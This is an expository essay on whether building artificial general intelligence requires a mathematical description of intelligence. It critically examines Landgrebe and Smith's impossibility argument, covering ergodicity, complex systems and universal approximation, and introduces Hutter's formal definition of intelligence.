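# Does building artificial general intelligence require a mathematical description of intelligence, or could biology produce it?

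## What does it mean to say that AGI needs a mathematical description?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be a system with intelligence as broad as a person's, whereas an ordinary program does one job, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, who did not know that paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). The aim of building such a system goes back to the start of the field. In 1955 John McCarthy and his colleagues proposed a summer workshop on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence could be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it" (quoted in Roitblat, 2025, *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*).

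That conjecture combines the claim that intelligence can be described precisely with the claim that such a description is the way to build an intelligent machine. Some people now accept the second claim but deny the first, and conclude that nobody will ever build AGI. Others expect AGI to come from training, evolution or living tissue, without anyone describing intelligence first.

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in what they measure. OpenAI's charter, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, uses economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, and *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) requires a system to adapt at least as generally as a human scientist. A few people reject the notion outright, including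 the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who denies that general intelligence exists in machines or in people. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that a claim of generality is ill-formed unless it specifies the range of tasks.

Here AGI means a system made by people that handles about as wide a range of problems as a human does, at least as well. The definition is based on what the system can do and leaves open how it works and what it is made of, so a dish of neurons could qualify on the same terms as a rack of chips.

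### Five kinds of description

"Mathematical description" can mean at least five things, and a person can consistently think one of them indispensable and another useless.

A *specification* is a mathematical statement of what counts as intelligent behaviour. It need not include a method for producing that behaviour. A *training recipe* is the architecture, objective and update rule used to produce a learning system. An *executable description* is a program, or a set of numerical weights, that a computer can run, whether or not anyone understands it. An *explanatory theory* is an account of why a system is intelligent that is good enough for someone to design another from principles. A *predictive model* is a mathematical model for calculating a system's future behaviour accurately enough to rely on the answer.

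For an older, hand-written chess program, the specification is the rulebook, which fixes the starting position, the legal moves and the condition for winning. Roitblat, following the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, calls this kind of problem well-structured, because a solver can check any proposed solution against a definite criterion. Engineers wrote the program line by line, so it has no training recipe, and its code is the executable description. There is also an explanatory theory of how it chooses moves. The program searches a tree of moves and countermoves, scores the positions at the ends of the branches, and picks the move that leaves it best off after the opponent's strongest replies. An engineer who knows this can explain why looking further ahead improves play, and can write a draughts program on the same plan.

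The idea of a predictive model is hard to apply even to a chess program. Running the same code on the same position with the same settings gives the same move, so in one sense the program is its own predictive model. But predicting a move usually takes about as much computation as the program uses to choose it. It also requires knowing the position, so nobody can say today what the program will play on move thirty of a game that has not started.

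AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at Go, is a half-way case. Bennett describes it as combining search, which explores sequences of moves within the rules, with neural networks, which estimate how likely a sequence is to win. The search can be explained in the same sort of way as in chess. The networks learned to make their estimates through training, without anyone first writing down the principles.

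With a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, the pattern shifts further. Its training objective is perfectly exact: reduce the error in predicting the next piece of text. But that is a specification of text prediction, and nobody thinks text prediction is what the word "intelligence" means. The nearest thing to a specification of intelligence in practical use is a list of tests. Hendrycks and colleagues divide human cognition into ten domains, give each a weight of 10%, and set tasks that draw on the tests psychologists use on people. In October 2025 they scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. The scores needed no account of how either model works. (A far more mathematical specification exists in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which no computer can run exactly.)

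The training recipe, by contrast, is complete. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list its parts: an architecture, a dataset, an objective and a learning rule. In its simplest form the rule is

θ(new) = θ(old) − η∇L(θ(old))

where θ is the list of the network's weights, L measures its error on the data, ∇L is the direction in weight-space that increases the error fastest, and η is the size of the step. Repeat this enough times and the weights that result are the executable description. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden", Simon and colleagues write, and every weight is open to measurement.

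Simon and colleagues write that neural networks perform many tasks at a superhuman level, but that there is "no unified scientific framework that explains why or how". Engineers found most of the methods for training them by trial and error. So we have a complete recipe and a complete executable description for a language model but little explanatory theory, although Simon and colleagues expect one to be developed.

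Its predictive models are partial. Simple empirical laws capture some large-scale quantities, such as how performance on test data changes with the scale of a model, but not what a model will do in a particular exchange. Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can give very different results when given the same task several times, because generative systems choose their outputs partly at random. One could fix the random numbers and rerun the weights, as with the chess program, but only for an input one already has.

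### The sense in which the claim is trivial

In mathematics, a function pairs each input with exactly one output. It is computable if a finite list of mechanical instructions produces the right output for every input. Alan Turing made this idea exact in the 1930s with the Turing machine, an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, one square at a time, following a finite table of rules. The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything an idealised person could calculate by following a mechanical procedure. Apart from their limited memory, everyday computers have the same powers and limits as Turing machines. For example, Turing and Church showed that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

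Anything that runs on a computer has an executable description, which is the program and its numbers. People who disagree about AGI agree on this. Schulz and Hastings, in *What is a machine?*, accept that only mathematical functions can run on digital computers, whether a programmer designed them or a training process found them. If AGI turns out to be software, then "AGI must be describable mathematically" is true, as it is of any software, including a spreadsheet. But that doesn't establish whether anyone had the description before the system existed, or whether anyone can produce an explanatory theory or a predictive model of the system, which is what people are arguing about.

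Any software AGI would trivially have a mathematical description, but that doesn't guarantee that such an AGI will ever exist. Someone who believes that no function we could obtain would behave intelligently enough can start from the same premise and conclude that software will never achieve AGI.

One reply comes from physics. David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal computing machine could perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. Brains are physical systems, so if the principle holds, a program that reproduces a brain is possible. Deutsch needed a quantum computer to make the principle work for quantum systems. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, point out that it remains an unproved conjecture about physics and that it presupposes the relevant equations and the brain's starting state. Even if such a program is possible,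 an engineer can't use it without a way to find out what it is.

### Simulating a thing and building another one

A program that simulates the air around a wing needs equations to calculate pressures and speeds, and it produces no lift. A workshop can build another wing that does produce lift, even if no one there can do those calculations. Simon and colleagues recall that early aircraft came from trial and error and the example of nature, and that these aircraft then helped motivate the aerodynamic theory that explained both them and birds.

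*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, which has no neurons. When an experimenter confines it to a maze or a network of channels with food at certain points, it settles into short, efficient routes between the food sources. The paper presents an equation for this, in which the final pattern of flow is the one that loses the least energy in transport. The equation is a good mathematical description, but the mould solves the problem without it. Its tubes grow and strengthen in response to local conditions, and the experimenter's walls limit where they can go.

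Simulating some activities is the same as doing them. Roitblat notes that chess is a formal game, which two computers can play without touching a piece, and a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. A simulated storm, by contrast, doesn't make anything wet. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the mind is more like chess or the storm. The disagreement matters less for AGI as defined here, because a simulation that handled the full range of human problems would meet the definition whatever else it lacked.

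### What each route requires

Six routes to AGI are worth examining. *Design from theory* means working out what intelligence is and then engineering it. *Training* means adjusting a network's weights using data or rewards. *Artificial evolution* means copying systems with variations and keeping those that do best. *Brain emulation* means building software that reproduces how a particular brain works, using a scan of its structure and models of its parts. *Grown neural tissue* means living neurons in culture, including brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional cultures grown from stem cells. *Altered humans or animals* means changing whole organisms, for instance by selecting embryos. The word "made" fits this last route poorly, because an ordinary child has general intelligence and nobody calls that intelligence artificial.

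The table gives what the makers must have in order to build the thing. Building it safely may take more.

| Route | Specification | Training recipe | Executable description | Explanatory theory | Predictive model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design from theory | Yes | No | Yes, if software; engineers write it | Yes | Not strictly; the theory may supply one |
| Training | In part: an objective | Yes | Yes; training produces it | No | No |
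| Artificial evolution | In part: a test of fitness, unless survival decides | Yes: rules for variation and selection | Only if software | No | No |
| Brain emulation | No | No | Yes; copied from a brain | Not of intelligence | Of the brain's parts |
| Grown neural tissue | No | Only if the makers train it | No | No | No |
| Altered humans or animals | No | No | No | No | At most, of single traits |

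Of the six routes to AGI, only design from theory needs an explanatory theory of intelligence. Anyone who says that AGI requires such a theory is therefore assuming that the other five routes will all fail, or that each implicitly relies on one.

Roitblat argues that training smuggles in human understanding. He lists seventeen things that people contribute to a generative model, including the training data, the number of layers, the choice of problems and the wording of the prompt. He lists only one contribution from the machine, which is adjusting the parameters. In his view, people do the hard part by turning a messy problem into a well-structured one, which the computer then solves. If he is right, a training recipe contains a good deal of human understanding, but that understanding is piecemeal and unstated, and falls far short of a theory of intelligence. His list also does not show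 that a better recipe would need such a theory.

The biological rows in the table are also not fully separate from the others. Schulz and Hastings cite DishBrain, a culture of around 800,000 human neurons that learned to play the video game Pong through artificial feedback. Its makers needed a feedback scheme, which is a kind of training recipe, but they had no program specifying how the neurons used that feedback.

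### Who holds which view

Landgrebe and Smith hold that AGI needs a mathematical model of intelligence and that nobody will ever obtain one, because human intelligence comes from a kind of system that mathematics can only partly capture. They regard trained networks as "huge implicit models" that fall short just as explicit models do.

McCarthy and his colleagues started from the hopeful view that a description of intelligence comes first and is within reach. Roitblat, more guarded, thinks general intelligence may be achievable after inventions and discoveries that are very hard to predict.

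The computer scientist Richard Sutton is usually cited for the view that search makes a mathematical description unnecessary. As Bennett presents it, Sutton's Bitter Lesson is that general-purpose methods can learn any behaviour given enough computing power, memory and data. Bennett grants that scale will eventually work, but says this claim depends entirely on the word "eventually".

Schulz and Hastings agree with Landgrebe and Smith that digital computers cannot reproduce human intelligence. But they point out that evolution produced our brains without explicit design, and suggest that people might make artefacts that also evolve. They think this is improbable and would be very slow, but argue that even a remote possibility is enough to refute a claim of impossibility.

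William Rapaport, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, questions how good the description has to be, since an imperfect model of the mind might work as well as a perfect one. Simon and colleagues think a theory of deep learning is possible, though they describe networks that already work without one. They compare this to the steam engine, which ran before thermodynamics could explain it.

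## Do Landgrebe and Smith show that AGI is mathematically impossible?

Jobst Landgrebe trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI company. Barry Smith is a philosopher known for his work on organising scientific data. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), argue that nobody will ever build AGI, and that the obstacle is mathematical. They kept the core argument in the second edition (2025), which has a new chapter on the status of physics. In outline it runs:

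- A1. To build AGI, engineers would need technology at least as intelligent as a human being.
- A2. They could get it only by emulating the human neurocognitive system (the brain and nervous system, as the source of thought) in software.
- B1. Emulating a system in software takes a mathematical model that can predict what the system will do.
- B2. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
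- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4. So nobody can emulate it in software.
- C. So AGI is impossible.

If A2, B1, B2 and B3 are all true, C follows. A1 follows directly from Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI, which is close to the one used here: an AI that matches human intelligence, or copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. Of the five kinds of mathematical description, B1 requires a predictive model, so a specification or a training recipe would not be enough. Landgrebe and Smith also go further than their title suggests, saying that engineers will never match even the general cognitive performance of a crow.

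Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three senses of "impossible". Something is technically impossible if nobody can do it with today's technology. Their example is controlled nuclear fusion that produces more energy than it consumes. Something is physically impossible if it would break a law of physics. A precisely stated problem is mathematically impossible if it has no solution, regardless of the data, hardware or talent available. Their examples include the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it will eventually stop, and finding a general formula for the motion of several bodies that attract each other by gravity. When they say AGI is impossible, they mainly mean mathematically impossible.

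They also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. But a perpetual motion machine would break the laws of thermodynamics, which physicists can state in a line or two and have tested for well over a century. The corresponding law for AGI would be B2, which is the claim Landgrebe and Smith have to establish.

### Older arguments against machine intelligence

Landgrebe and Smith expect readers to confuse their argument with that of Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who wrote *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972. Fjelland (2024), in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*, summarizes Dreyfus's conclusion as the claim that computers cannot acquire human-like intelligence because they have no body, no childhood and no cultural practice. At the time, AI mostly meant programs that followed hand-written logical rules. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote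 a widely used AI textbook, later suggested that Dreyfus should have put "rule-based systems without learning" in his title. Landgrebe and Smith think Dreyfus was right about those systems, but they want an argument that also covers neural networks and any future software. They therefore start from the mathematics of complex systems instead of from Martin Heidegger's philosophy, as Dreyfus did. Fjelland accepts their case against AGI.

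The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose also argued from mathematics, but they started from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In any consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic, there is a true statement that the system cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so no such system can be a full model of the mathematician's mind.

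Savelyev (2018), in *Non-computability of human intelligence*, shows where a simple version of this argument fails, although he defends a related one. Suppose an experimenter gives a mathematician the specification of a machine and tells her that it computes everything she will ever assert. She can construct a statement that the machine cannot prove. But to know that the statement is true, she must know that the machine makes no errors, and she has no grounds for believing that unless she already knows that the machine is a model of her. Turing had earlier raised another objection, that human reasoning may be inconsistent.

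Landgrebe and Smith's argument relies on none of this. Lucas and Penrose think that human minds do something no computer could compute. Landgrebe and Smith claim instead that nobody can come to know the dynamics of a complex system, and they state in their October 2026 paper that they do not regard those dynamics as uncomputable once someone knows them.

### What makes a system complex

Landgrebe and Smith list seven properties of complex systems. The table follows Jonathan Simon's (2023) summary of them in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*.

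| Property | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Elements join and leave the system, and new kinds of element or interaction can appear |
| Element-dependent interactions | Different elements do different jobs, like the proteins in a cell, and the jobs can change |
| Force overlay | The fundamental forces of physics act together |
| Non-ergodicity | An average over the system's possible states does not give the course it actually takes |
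| Drivenness | Energy from outside keeps the system from settling into equilibrium |
| Context dependence | The boundary between the system and its surroundings keeps changing |
| Chaos | Small differences at the start grow into large ones |

Landgrebe and Smith say that any one of the seven properties is enough to make a system complex, although organisms have all seven. A logic system, in their terms, has none of them. A nuclear reactor in normal operation is a logic system, but it becomes a complex system if it gets out of control.

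Because the threshold is so low, B2 can't mean that complex systems are entirely beyond mathematics. Three bodies in space can move chaotically, and no general formula gives their paths. Yet NASA landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought back samples, and it deliberately changed the course of a second asteroid, 160 metres across. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) uses these missions to show that good approximations are often available when exact solutions aren't.

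Landgrebe and Smith can accept this, because B2 is about models that are "synoptic" and "adequate". An engineer could use a synoptic model to build or emulate the system. A model is adequate relative to a list of requirements if an engineer can use it to make something that meets them all. An approximate model can be adequate, provided its errors don't prevent the result from meeting the requirements. So B2 has no definite meaning until someone specifies the requirements, and much of the dispute is about what they are.

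B3, that the brain is a complex system, is the least controversial premise. Simon doubts that a healthy brain is fully chaotic and mentions evidence that it may instead operate near the edge of chaos. This hardly matters if one property is enough to make a system complex, because the brain plainly runs on outside energy and constantly exchanges signals with its surroundings.

### Ergodicity and learning from the past

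In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith set out what they call the formal core of the argument, which concerns ergodicity. This property is defined for a system that moves from state to state in steps, following a rule T. The probabilities of the states don't change over time. A set of states is invariant if the system never enters or leaves it. The system is ergodic if every invariant set has probability 0 or 1. This means its states can't be divided into two regions, each with positive probability, that the system never moves between.

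George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in an ergodic system, for almost every starting state x,

(1/n) × [f(x) + f(Tx) + f(T²x) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] → E[f] as n grows

where f is any quantity one might measure. The left side is the average of f over one long run. E[f] is its average over all possible states, weighted by their probability. For an ergodic system, then, an observer can learn the second average by watching a single run for long enough. Landgrebe and Smith also use a looser definition that covers any process: it is non-ergodic if the average over one run fails to settle down, or settles on something other than the average over all runs.

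They illustrate this with a gamble from a 2019 article by Ole Peters. In each round a player has an equal chance of multiplying his wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the average wealth of a very large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses one has multiplied his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 in two rounds, which is √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%. If everyone starts with $100, the average after 100 rounds is about $13,150. A player with 50 wins and 50 losses has about 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for nearly all of the average.

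Landgrebe and Smith then turn to machine learning. A learning system reduces its average error on the training examples,

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

where f(x) is the system's answer to input x, y is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how bad the mistake is. Engineers treat this number as an estimate of the true risk, which is the expected error on new cases. The estimate is trustworthy if the new cases come from the same probability distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that when a non-ergodic process generates the data, the distribution a system meets in use differs from the one it trained on, so good results in training guarantee nothing. Human intelligence and its environment are both non-ergodic, they argue, so this will always be so.

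This step fails because a process can be non-ergodic without its distribution changing. Suppose half the coins in a bag land heads 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. Someone draws one coin and tosses it forever. Before anyone has seen a toss, the chance of heads is 50% on both the first toss and the millionth, and the chance of two heads in a row is 34% at any point in the sequence. Statisticians call such a process stationary. It is not ergodic, because the proportion of heads in any one run settles at 80% or 20%, never at the overall average of 50%. Formally, the runs that settle at 80% make up an invariant set with probability ½.

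Nevertheless, a learner can find the bias from a single run. Each head multiplies the odds that this is an 80% coin by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After ten tosses with eight heads and two tails, the odds are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1. The learner can then predict heads every time and be right on 80% of tosses, the best anyone could do. A learner who knew nothing about the bag could estimate the bias by counting heads. After 10,000 tosses, the proportion of heads will usually be within one percentage point of the coin's true bias.

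A distribution can also shift in an ergodic process. Suppose someone keeps one coin of each type and swaps them at random moments, about once every 10,000 tosses. Every long enough run now averages 50% heads, so the process is ergodic. But a learner who trains on 1,000 tosses will usually have seen only one coin, and will predict badly after the next swap.

A mismatch between training and use is therefore what breaks the guarantee, and non-ergodicity is neither necessary nor sufficient for such a mismatch. The formal definition of ergodicity assumes that the probabilities stay fixed, so it can't describe a process whose distribution drifts. Birkhoff's result also has a version for systems that are stationary but not ergodic, in which the average over a run still converges, but to a value that depends on the region the run is in. A learner in such a system gets no information about regions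 it never visits. This matters if someone trains the learner in one region and uses it in another, but it doesn't prevent the learner from learning about the region it is in.

Even where the distribution does shift, the lack of a guarantee that a system will succeed means only that it may fail, not that it must. A driver who learned in Spain has no mathematical guarantee that she will manage on Norwegian roads in January, but she may still manage.

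Landgrebe and Smith anticipate a similar objection, that non-ergodic wealth is easy to model in Peters's gamble because someone could watch a player, notice the two multipliers and calculate both averages. They answer that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", whose behaviour doesn't show recurrent patterns, and they could give the same answer about the coin.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that markets, politics and conversation are less regular than coins. But the coin is a counterexample to the inference from non-ergodicity to failed learning, and one clear counterexample is enough to show that the inference is mathematically invalid. If machines can't learn real systems because their patterns don't last, then the lack of lasting patterns explains the failure, and the theory of ergodicity adds nothing. Landgrebe and Smith would instead need the premise that the human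 world has too few lasting patterns, at any level of description, for a machine to learn to act in it as well as people do. That may be true, but it is a claim about the world that would have to be tested by observation.

Human intelligence is also evidence against Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They say that the brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is what intelligence is. But a newborn baby can't do this, and an adult who handles a novel situation well has had decades of experience and has a nervous system that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. If nothing in the past were a guide to new situations, that history would be useless to her too.

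Landgrebe and Smith might answer that brains use the past in a way no trained model can. Their favourite example is conversation. After a few exchanges, they say, there are more possible conversations than stars in the universe, so nobody can collect a representative sample to train on. But children don't hear a representative sample either, and they learn to converse. If brains generalise in some special way, the argument must show that a machine can't do the same, and the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't show that.

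### Is there a proof that the models cannot exist?

Turing proved that no program can decide every case of the halting problem by assuming that one could and deriving a contradiction. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, William Rapaport, a computer scientist who works on cognition, points out that Landgrebe and Smith cite this result as a model of mathematical impossibility but offer no such proof for B2. He distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems adequately from the claim that no such method can exist. Rapaport thinks that Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim but that their evidence shows only the weaker one.

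Most of that evidence is a survey of the known types of model. Simon describes a long chapter in which Landgrebe and Smith explain why each type falls short for complex systems. He finds this a strong case that adequate models will be unobtainable at least sometimes. He adds that mathematicians have proved some questions about dynamical systems undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them in every case. But nobody has shown that building an intelligent machine would involve answering those questions.

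A survey of known methods can't rule out unknown ones, however thorough it is. Landgrebe and Smith say that a new method would have to be a bigger advance than the calculus of Newton and Leibniz, and that physicists as eminent as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that it would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and notes that none of our hunter-gatherer ancestors could have imagined calculus. I think such a survey justifies some pessimism about a general mathematics of complex systems, since very able people have looked for one and failed, but it doesn't prove C in the way that Turing proved the halting problem unsolvable.

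Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of proven impossibility still allow partial or approximate solutions. Programmers can determine whether many particular programs halt, even though no program can decide this for every program. NASA steers spacecraft by approximation because no general formula gives the motion of several bodies under gravity. A proof that no method handles every complex system would still leave open whether some method handles enough of what an AGI would have to do.

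### How good does the model have to be?

Rapaport's main objection is that an imperfect model might be good enough. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars would need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have it, and that the sensible comparison is the number of serious accidents. He also argues that every model leaves things out, including the models in people's heads, and that a mind that tried to account for everything could never act.

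In a 2024 reply to their critics, Landgrebe and Smith denied ever demanding a perfect emulation, and their definition of "adequate" supports this denial. They said that nobody understands how even a foraging parrot masters a new situation, so nobody has any idea how to produce an emulation "at any level of exactness". But this argument assumes that one must understand an ability in order to produce it, which is the point in dispute.

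Their book also gives a more mathematical answer, which is that approximations of a complex system are bound to fail because the results drift away from reality exponentially fast. That is a good reason to distrust long-range forecasts of a chaotic system, but Simon shows why it may not matter for AGI. Forecasters can't say far in advance exactly which houses a particular hurricane will hit, but they can build a model hurricane that behaves the way hurricanes do. Similarly, Simon argues, it may be impossible to build a copy of a particular person that would make all of that person's choices, yet possible to build a new system with human-level intelligence. He compares this to the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine and sampler that people made music with even though it couldn't reproduce the fine timing of a human drummer.

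I think this is the most damaging of the objections, because it uses Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of adequacy. An AGI has to handle about as wide a range of problems as a human does. It doesn't have to match any particular brain's future step by step, which is what exponential drift would rule out. Simon acknowledges that his argument doesn't prove that a system of the right general kind is achievable, but it removes the reason Landgrebe and Smith give for thinking it isn't.

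An AGI might also need excellent predictions because its surroundings are full of complex systems. Simon asks how well people cope with those surroundings. Nobody knows whether it will rain at three o'clock a month from now, so people pack sun cream and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the market. Humans don't cope if coping means acting as though they had an adequate model of the weather or the economy. If it means getting by with rules of thumb, Simon sees no reason why computers couldn't do it too. Landgrebe and Smith responded that the argument he was attacking isn't theirs. But their definition of AGI includes coping with the human world, so they need to say how much coping is enough.

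Rapaport also asks what turbulence has to do with thinking, since Landgrebe and Smith spend much effort showing that nobody can predict turbulent flow. They answered that blood flows turbulently in the vessels that supply the brain, and that the brain's electrical activity has features of turbulence. If they are right, a molecule-by-molecule model of the brain would be hopeless, but that wouldn't show that intelligence depends on the details of the turbulence. Chess programs, for example, play without the blood flow that a human player's brain needs.

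Landgrebe and Smith also argue for B2 on the grounds that any computable model is a logic system, as is the computer that runs it, so the model can never be part of the complex system it approximates. Simon objects that this confuses what a model is with what it represents. A flat map can still represent a mountain. He also mentions the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. The rule fits in two sentences, but to find out what a large pattern will do, you generally have to run it. Landgrebe and Smith replied that a logic system can produce output that resembles a complex system's without becoming a complex system. That is true, but AGI as they define it has to match what humans can do, and their definition doesn't require it to be a complex system.

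It's also not clear that neural networks lack the seven properties. Simon notes that a network's parameters keep changing during training, and that training can get stuck in one region of possible settings and never reach better ones. He adds that a tiny difference can decide which region it ends up in. Landgrebe and Smith say that a trained model is deterministic once it is in use. But a system can be both deterministic and chaotic, and they call one of the seven properties "deterministic chaos".

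### Universal approximation and the physics of the brain

Two general results seem to favour the possibility of AGI, and Landgrebe and Smith try to disarm both. One is the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and his colleagues proved for simple neural networks in 1989. Take any continuous function f from lists of numbers to lists of numbers, on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Choose any margin of error ε, however small. Then some network of the form

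g(x) = C · σ(Ax + b)

stays within ε of f for every input x in the set. Here A, b and C hold the network's weights, and σ is a fixed function that the network applies to each number separately. Almost any continuous σ will do, as long as it isn't a polynomial. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, some network comes as close to it as anyone likes.

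Landgrebe and Smith give three replies. First, the theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training on finite data will find them. Second, it applies to a fixed range of inputs, whereas the situations people meet are open-ended. Third, it requires a stable function to approximate, and they think intelligence has none.

The reply about training is correct, and it means the theorem does not prove that AGI is coming. The other two replies are weaker. The number of possible messages of up to a million characters is enormous but finite, so describing them does not require an open-ended set of inputs. As for stability, the right answer to "What time is it?" changes every minute, but the function that takes the question and a clock reading and returns the answer stays the same. Much of what looks like a shifting function may be a fixed one with more inputs. Landgrebe and Smith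 themselves conclude that networks' ability to represent functions is not the limiting factor.

The other result is Deutsch's proposal that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, brains included, which is known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. In quantum physics, the state of an isolated system after time t comes from applying

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

to its state at the start, where H describes the energies and interactions of all the particles and ħ is a constant of nature.

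Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody could ever fill in this equation for a brain, because that would require specifying H and the starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They add that even a perfect simulation would give only one course of events in a non-ergodic system, so it would not predict an open environment.

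Landgrebe and Smith are surely right that nobody will measure 10²⁶ particles in a living brain. But they concede more than they admit. If the dynamics of a brain are computable once known, then mathematics doesn't forbid a program that behaves like a person. The obstacle is that we can't get the data, which in their own scheme looks like technical or possibly physical impossibility, not mathematical impossibility. It also applies only to someone who wants to copy an existing brain particle by particle. Someone training a network sets the initial weights at random and doesn't have to measure a starting state. A simulated person would follow just one course of events, but this isn't a weakness, because every actual person does the same, and we credit people with general intelligence even though they can't forecast their surroundings.

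### Does engineering need a predictive model?

That leaves A2, that emulating the human mind is the only way to build AGI, and B1, that an emulation requires a predictive model. In their 2024 reply, Landgrebe and Smith stated the idea behind B1 more generally. They said that engineers can build something to meet given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts how it will behave.

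But in the same reply they remarked that machines need some scheme for testing them, which need not be mathematical, and that there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a car or an aeroplane through its tyres. Tyre engineers do use formulas, but they fitted them to test measurements rather than deriving them from the physics of rubber and asphalt. Whether or not these formulas count as a model, the example is hard to reconcile with the general principle, because people developed tyres by trying them out and keeping the ones that gripped.

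People have often built technology before they had a full theory of how it worked, as they did with the steam engine and the first aircraft. Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems that can't be fully analysed mathematically include steam engines and computers, which people build all the time. He also quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying that we can fly although we still don't understand feathers. Vaccination is perhaps a closer parallel, because the immune system is complex in Landgrebe and Smith's sense. Edward Jenner began vaccinating people against smallpox in 1796, when nobody knew what a virus or an antibody was or how to predict an immune response.

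These cases refute the idea that engineering always needs a predictive model, but they don't show that AGI can be built without one. Jenner and the engine builders each wanted one definite effect and could find out fairly quickly whether something worked. Anyone trying to build general intelligence by trial and error needs tests that show whether a system is getting more general, and such tests are hard to devise.

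Machine learning already proceeds partly by trial and error, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge. In their 2024 reply, they quoted Landgrebe's own description of neural-network design as "like alchemy", because designers try out data and architectures until something works. He was writing about AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, which he called one of the highest achievements of human culture. AlphaFold is not an example of general intelligence, since it works best on proteins related to those whose structures are already known, but its designers didn't need a predictive model of it to build it.

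A2 is harder to assess, because Landgrebe and Smith reject the alternatives in scattered parts of the book. It's false for narrow tasks, as they acknowledge. They call AlphaGo's success at Go stunning, and nobody made AlphaGo by emulating a Go player's nervous system. So they need a reason why general intelligence should be different, and Rapaport sees no argument that it is. He thinks AI researchers want to find out how much of cognition a computer can carry out, and that emulating a brain is only one way to try. In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that even a device nobody has thought of yet would be a logic system, and so couldn't run the processes of a complex system. (They made an exception for conceiving children, which they agreed creates intelligence without mathematics.) Their argument again assumes that only a complex system can be generally intelligent.

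Without A2, their argument supports the narrower conclusion that nobody will reach AGI by modelling the human brain accurately enough to predict it. That conclusion doesn't cover trained networks. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith hold that such networks can emulate the human mind only partially, as a weather forecast partially emulates the weather. Only testing the systems on unfamiliar problems can show how far a partial emulation can go. Landgrebe and Smith dispute the test scores that AI companies report, but they accept that bad tests don't prove AGI impossible.

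## Is there already a mathematical definition of general intelligence, and does it help to build one?

A mathematical definition of general intelligence already exists. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter set it out in a series of papers and a 2005 book, and he and Shane Legg then turned it into a formula that gives any agent a score. The definition specifies perfectly intelligent behaviour but not how to produce it. Hutter believes that building AGI should start from a theory of this kind, and some people who reject his mathematics agree on that point.

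### The case for starting with theory

Hutter (2012) argues in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the main problem with AI research is the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence. Researchers extend one limited algorithm after another and can't say which is closer to the goal. He expects a formal definition to do for intelligence what formal definitions did for temperature, energy and infinity. To people who think intelligence is too messy for a formula, he replies that repeating the rule z → z² + c produces an endlessly detailed fractal, and that all of chemistry follows from a compact physical theory. He grants that human intelligence may be messy to model, but his claim is about ideal rational behaviour.

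Ben Goertzel, who has worked on AGI designs since the 1990s, prefers to begin with a general account of what a mind is, but for a different reason. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), he argues that the evidence about general intelligence is scant for something so complex, and skewed toward what is easy to study. Experiments on vision are relatively easy, for instance, so the mammalian visual system has had an outsized influence on AI. He thinks anyone who extrapolates from the best-studied cases will copy their peculiarities.

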